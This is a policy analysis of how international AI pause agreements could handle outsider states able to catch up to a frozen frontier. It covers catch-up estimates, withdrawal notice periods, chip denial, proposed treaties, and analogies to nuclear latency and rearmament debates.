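Gan's model covers two rivals that have both signed an agreement. The follower already has a working laboratory six months behind the frontier, whereas a latent third state such as Germany would have to set up a program before it could catch up. In compute alone, the two are similar. The follower's own research is as fast as about 1.7% of the leader's compute would allow, and Germany's 50,000 H100-equivalents are about 3% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. A pause would shorten Germany's time to target, but only to the time it needs to build a team and train several generations of models.

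An outsider's compute also grows only if someone sells it chips. Gan finds that halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens its initial catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3, while halving how fast it absorbs the leader's knowledge lengthens it to 14.9. Secrecy would therefore delay a rival close to the frontier more than slower chip growth would. A state with very few chips probably depends more on buying them, at least until better methods let it manage with those it has.

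The rivals Gan describes also pay for as many inspections as they need, but an outsider has not agreed to any. The signatories would have to rely on satellites, customs records and spies, which reveal new data centers much better than they reveal research.

Restarting is also more complicated than in the model, where the leader restarts and the race resumes. If the Emirates started a crash program, the United States and China would have to decide together how to respond. If the United States restarted on its own to stay ahead of the Emirates, China would have to assume that the pause was over.

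Each additional capable outsider makes it more likely that at least one will start a crash program during a pause. Suppose there are five, and each has a 5% chance per year of starting one. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one starts during a five-year pause is 72%. The 5% is only an illustration, but signatories should worry about outsiders as a group, because the combined risk can be high even if each one seems unlikely to act.

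### Would the signatories leave?

States have left arms control treaties partly because of countries that never signed them. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defenses against missiles. When the United States left it in 2002, President George W. Bush said that it hindered protection against "future terrorist or rogue-state missile attacks", as Finke recounts. Those states had far fewer missiles than Russia. In 2019 the United States left a treaty with Russia on intermediate-range missiles, mainly over alleged Russian violations, but American officials also complained that China, which was not a party, was free to build such missiles. The United States had other reasons to leave both treaties, so outsiders probably did not cause the withdrawals on their own, though they made them easier to justify.

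A state that passes a frozen frontier might not stay ahead for long, because the leaders would still have their chips and researchers. In Gan's example, a follower that cheats throughout a 36-month pause passes the leader's frozen level. The leader then restarts and still reaches the model's final capability level first, in month 39.6. A latent state with few chips would probably lose its lead sooner.

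Signatories would therefore have good reason to leave only if a short lead could do lasting harm, for example by letting the outsider cripple their computer networks. Signatories who mainly fear losing control of AI would care little about who is ahead, because any state that passed the frontier could build a dangerous system. Restarting the race would increase that danger, so they would prefer to stop the outsider.

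Finke would include a right to withdraw from an agreement only because states outside it might be able to build frontier AI. In Finke's scenario, China and NATO's members, including Germany, sign the agreement, but some states with much weaker but still real capability may not, possibly including Japan and the Gulf monarchies. A signatory could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances after giving notice. Finke bases the notice period on how fast an outsider could build a data center if it had just acquired enough chips for a training run at the agreement's limit and was starting construction. The fastest such project so far took about four months, so Finke recommends four months' notice to let signatories leave in time to stay ahead.

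Four months is probably more cautious than necessary. An outsider that finished its data center that quickly would still need over three months for one 100-day training run, plus time to recruit a team and run experiments. The notice could be longer if the signatories watched for the start of a program:

**longest safe notice = outsider's time to target − months until signatories notice − months they need to restart**

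On the fast estimate, the Emirates would catch up in 20 months. If the program were detected in month 5 and restarting took three months, the longest safe notice would be 12 months. Finke's shorter notice period makes more sense if, as Finke assumes, the signatories cannot predict how many chips outsiders will get.

Scher and colleagues also choose 12 months, but their reason is to allow time to disarm the state that is leaving. During the notice period, that state would have to give up its large chip clusters and chip-making machines or disable them under supervision. Lengthening the notice period protects signatories from one another but leaves them more exposed to outsiders. An agreement could avoid part of this trade-off by letting all members relax the limits together once an outsider passed an agreed point, so nobody would have to withdraw.

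### How proposed agreements treat outsiders

The draft treaty by Scher and his co-authors gives states strong reasons to join. Only members could run large numbers of AI chips, and they would have to keep any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents in a monitored facility. Members could normally buy chips from one another but would refuse outsiders by default. A council, initially the United States and China, would have to agree unanimously before anyone sold chip-making machines, even to a member. Otherwise a state could join, build a chip industry and leave. The council could also limit global AI chip production. Outsiders could still rent monitored chips in member states, though members could end that access.

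If an outsider tried to build superintelligence, members would first pressure it with sanctions and visa bans. If that failed, they could sabotage the program, seize chips or, as a last resort, destroy data centers by military force. They would treat a state that had withdrawn the same way. A threat of military force would not be very credible against an American ally such as Japan, so members would have to rely mainly on restricting its access to chips and trade.

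The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents a less restrictive proposal, called Plan A. The group makes forecasts and is led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. Under Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They pause frontier development in 2035, when AI is at the level of top human experts, and resume it in 2040. The agreement eventually includes every country with a major AI program or an important part of the chip supply chain. Each government regulates its own companies, and the other governments check that it does.

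A five-year pause is longer than any of the estimates above for how long a state with open chip supply would take to reach a frozen frontier, and about as long as the minimum for a state that has to make its own chips. Plan A would therefore need either to include the latent states or to keep chips from them. Its pause would start from a more advanced frontier than today's, which might take longer to reach.

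The plan mainly addresses secret projects, and the AI Futures Project puts the chance that one would succeed in its scenario below 10%. That estimate does not cover a latent state outside the agreement, which could work openly. The project is less confident about the agreement as a whole. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that the project puts the chance of a collapse or serious damage within ten years at about 48%. Friedman objects that two governments can share a fear without having a bargain that each has reason to keep. The same objection applies to a state such as the Emirates, which might share the fear of uncontrolled AI and still hope that others will bear the burden of restraint.

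One safeguard in these proposals could make the problem worse. Plan A and Scher et al. both suggest that rivals could put data centers in third countries, where others could seize or destroy them if the deal failed. The host countries would then have large numbers of chips in their territory, which would bring them closer to a program of their own even if they could not easily operate the chips.

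Proposals stay vague about outsiders partly because nobody has measured how fast they could catch up. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) list about 400 open research questions. Several are about breakout time, meaning how long a state would need to produce a chip like the H100, build a hidden data center or reach a given level of capability, depending on where it starts. They also ask how likely countries other than the United States and China are to become competitive, either by having many chips at home or by obtaining an American model's weights. The estimates above for Japan, Germany and the Gulf roughly answer a few of these questions, but they assume nobody is trying to hide the program.

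### Denying chips to everyone else

If the leading states and the chip-making states all sign, they could keep everyone else's progress slow by refusing to supply them. This is the strongest argument against worrying about latent states. A United Nations (2025) brief on verifying AI agreements gives three reasons: frontier AI needs a great deal of compute, large clusters are easy to detect, and suppliers can withhold chips but not algorithms. On the estimates above, a state cut off in this way would need at least 60 months to build its own frontier model.

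China's experience supports this only in part. Anthropic calls American chip controls "incredibly successful" and attributes the strength of Chinese models to talent, loopholes and distillation, but it competes with Chinese laboratories and favors tighter controls, so it has an interest in saying so. Still, a wide agreement would close some of these routes. China would stop being a separate source of chips and open-weight models, and the leaders would not be making new models for outsiders to distill.

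The agreement would need the cooperation of the United States, China, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. It would also need Germany's, because German companies make the mirrors and lasers in ASML's most advanced machines. Japan and Germany are thus latent AI states that would also have to help enforce the ban. The leading AI states would have to offer them enough to join, and could hardly deny them chips if they refused, because both could interrupt chip production in return. The Gulf monarchies have no comparable leverage, so denying chips would work best against them.

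Denying chips to outsiders does not remove the ones they already have, although American companies could lock or remove the many they own abroad if their government signed the agreement. The Emirati state probably controls fewer than 90,000 H100-equivalents. If methods improved at the rate in the table, the smaller required fleet would shrink to that size in just over a year. Denying chips would therefore delay outsiders much less if research were not also limited.

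Ordinary computers could also become a loophole. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that a secret project might need 5 to 10% of the world's computers, which no government could gather unnoticed. Rapid growth in production could change that, so Plan A suggests capping the output of consumer chips, or redesigning them so they cannot train AI, if production heads toward about twice its current level.

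### Schell and Schelling on rearmament

Nuclear strategists had a similar debate about what would happen if every country gave up its nuclear weapons, since those countries would still know how to build new ones.

Jonathan Schell, an American writer, thought this could keep the peace. In *The Abolition* (1984), he proposed that countries abolish their nuclear weapons but remain able to rebuild them. An aggressor would know that its victim could rearm and retaliate fairly quickly, so it would gain little by cheating. He would also have allowed defenses against nuclear attack, so that a cheater with only a few bombs could not be sure of using them successfully.

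The economist Thomas Schelling drew the opposite conclusion in *A World Without Nuclear Weapons?* (2009). He expected a dozen or so countries to keep plans for rebuilding their weapons at very short notice, along with plans to attack one another's nuclear facilities first. In any serious crisis, each would fear that another had already started rebuilding. Whichever country had the first few bombs could threaten the others or destroy their facilities. Schelling thought this would be more dangerous than the existing balance, in which each side could retaliate even if the other struck first.

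The disagreement depends on how much of an advantage a head start gives. Schell's scheme works if the victim can rearm before the cheater has won. That is plausible for bombs, because a country that rebuilds its arsenal second can still retaliate. With AI, a country that restarts second could fall further behind if better AI helps its owner make faster progress. But an AI system needs time and many chips to have much effect, so the first country to finish training may not gain an immediate advantage.

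Gan's model offers one way to compare the two positions. Suppose two countries have equal capability and compute, and a lead is decisive once it equals a certain number of months of progress at full speed. If that number is six, the agreement never holds, and Schelling's fear is justified. If it is 12, the agreement holds until month 12.4. Equal readiness leaves each country less time to respond than the leader has in Gan's main example, though Schell hoped it would deter cheating.

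An AI pause that keeps chips in existence is closer to Schelling's nervous world, because a government could restart its laboratories within days or weeks. Scher and his co-authors accept this risk so that people can keep using existing AI. They estimate that if the signatories dismantled all AI chips and the industry behind them, a state might need a decade or more to rebuild. Dismantling them would give others far more time to intervene, but it would also remove most of the leaders' advantage over latent states, which is one reason the leaders would probably refuse.

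### Does latency deter or provoke?

The nuclear record offers some evidence on how states react to another state's latency, though researchers disagree. Fuhrmann and Tkach found that states with enrichment or reprocessing plants were less likely to be targeted in military disputes. In *Influence Without Arms*, Fuhrmann finds that latency can deter attacks and increase a state's influence, but can also cause conflict and arms races. The benefits are greater for states that hold back from a weapons program.

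Mehta and Whitlark were more skeptical in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency* (2017). They found little evidence that latency protects a state the way nuclear weapons are supposed to, and they stressed drawbacks such as pressure from governments that fear the state will build a bomb. Part of the disagreement may come from the small number of cases. States in dangerous regions also have more reason to acquire latency, so latent states may have more disputes even if latency doesn't provoke them.

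In *Leveraging Latency* (2023), Tristan Volpe argues that a state gains most in bargaining from an intermediate level of nuclear capability. Nobody believes its threat to build a bomb if it has too little capability, or its promise to stop in return for concessions if it has too much.

For AI, these findings suggest that signatories should pay more attention to what a latent state is doing than to what it could do. If Japan had many chips in commercial use but no frontier program, it would threaten a pause less than a state hurriedly assembling a laboratory. Japan could also make its restraint more credible by admitting inspectors, even if it did not sign.

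Volpe's argument also implies that latent states could demand large concessions for joining. Germany or Japan might ask for guaranteed access to the best existing models, or for a seat on the council that sets the limits. Their bargaining position would improve during a pause if methods kept getting better, so the leaders would be better off settling with them before the pause begins. The Gulf monarchies would have less to offer once they could no longer buy chips, so they have a reason to import as many as possible before any agreement.
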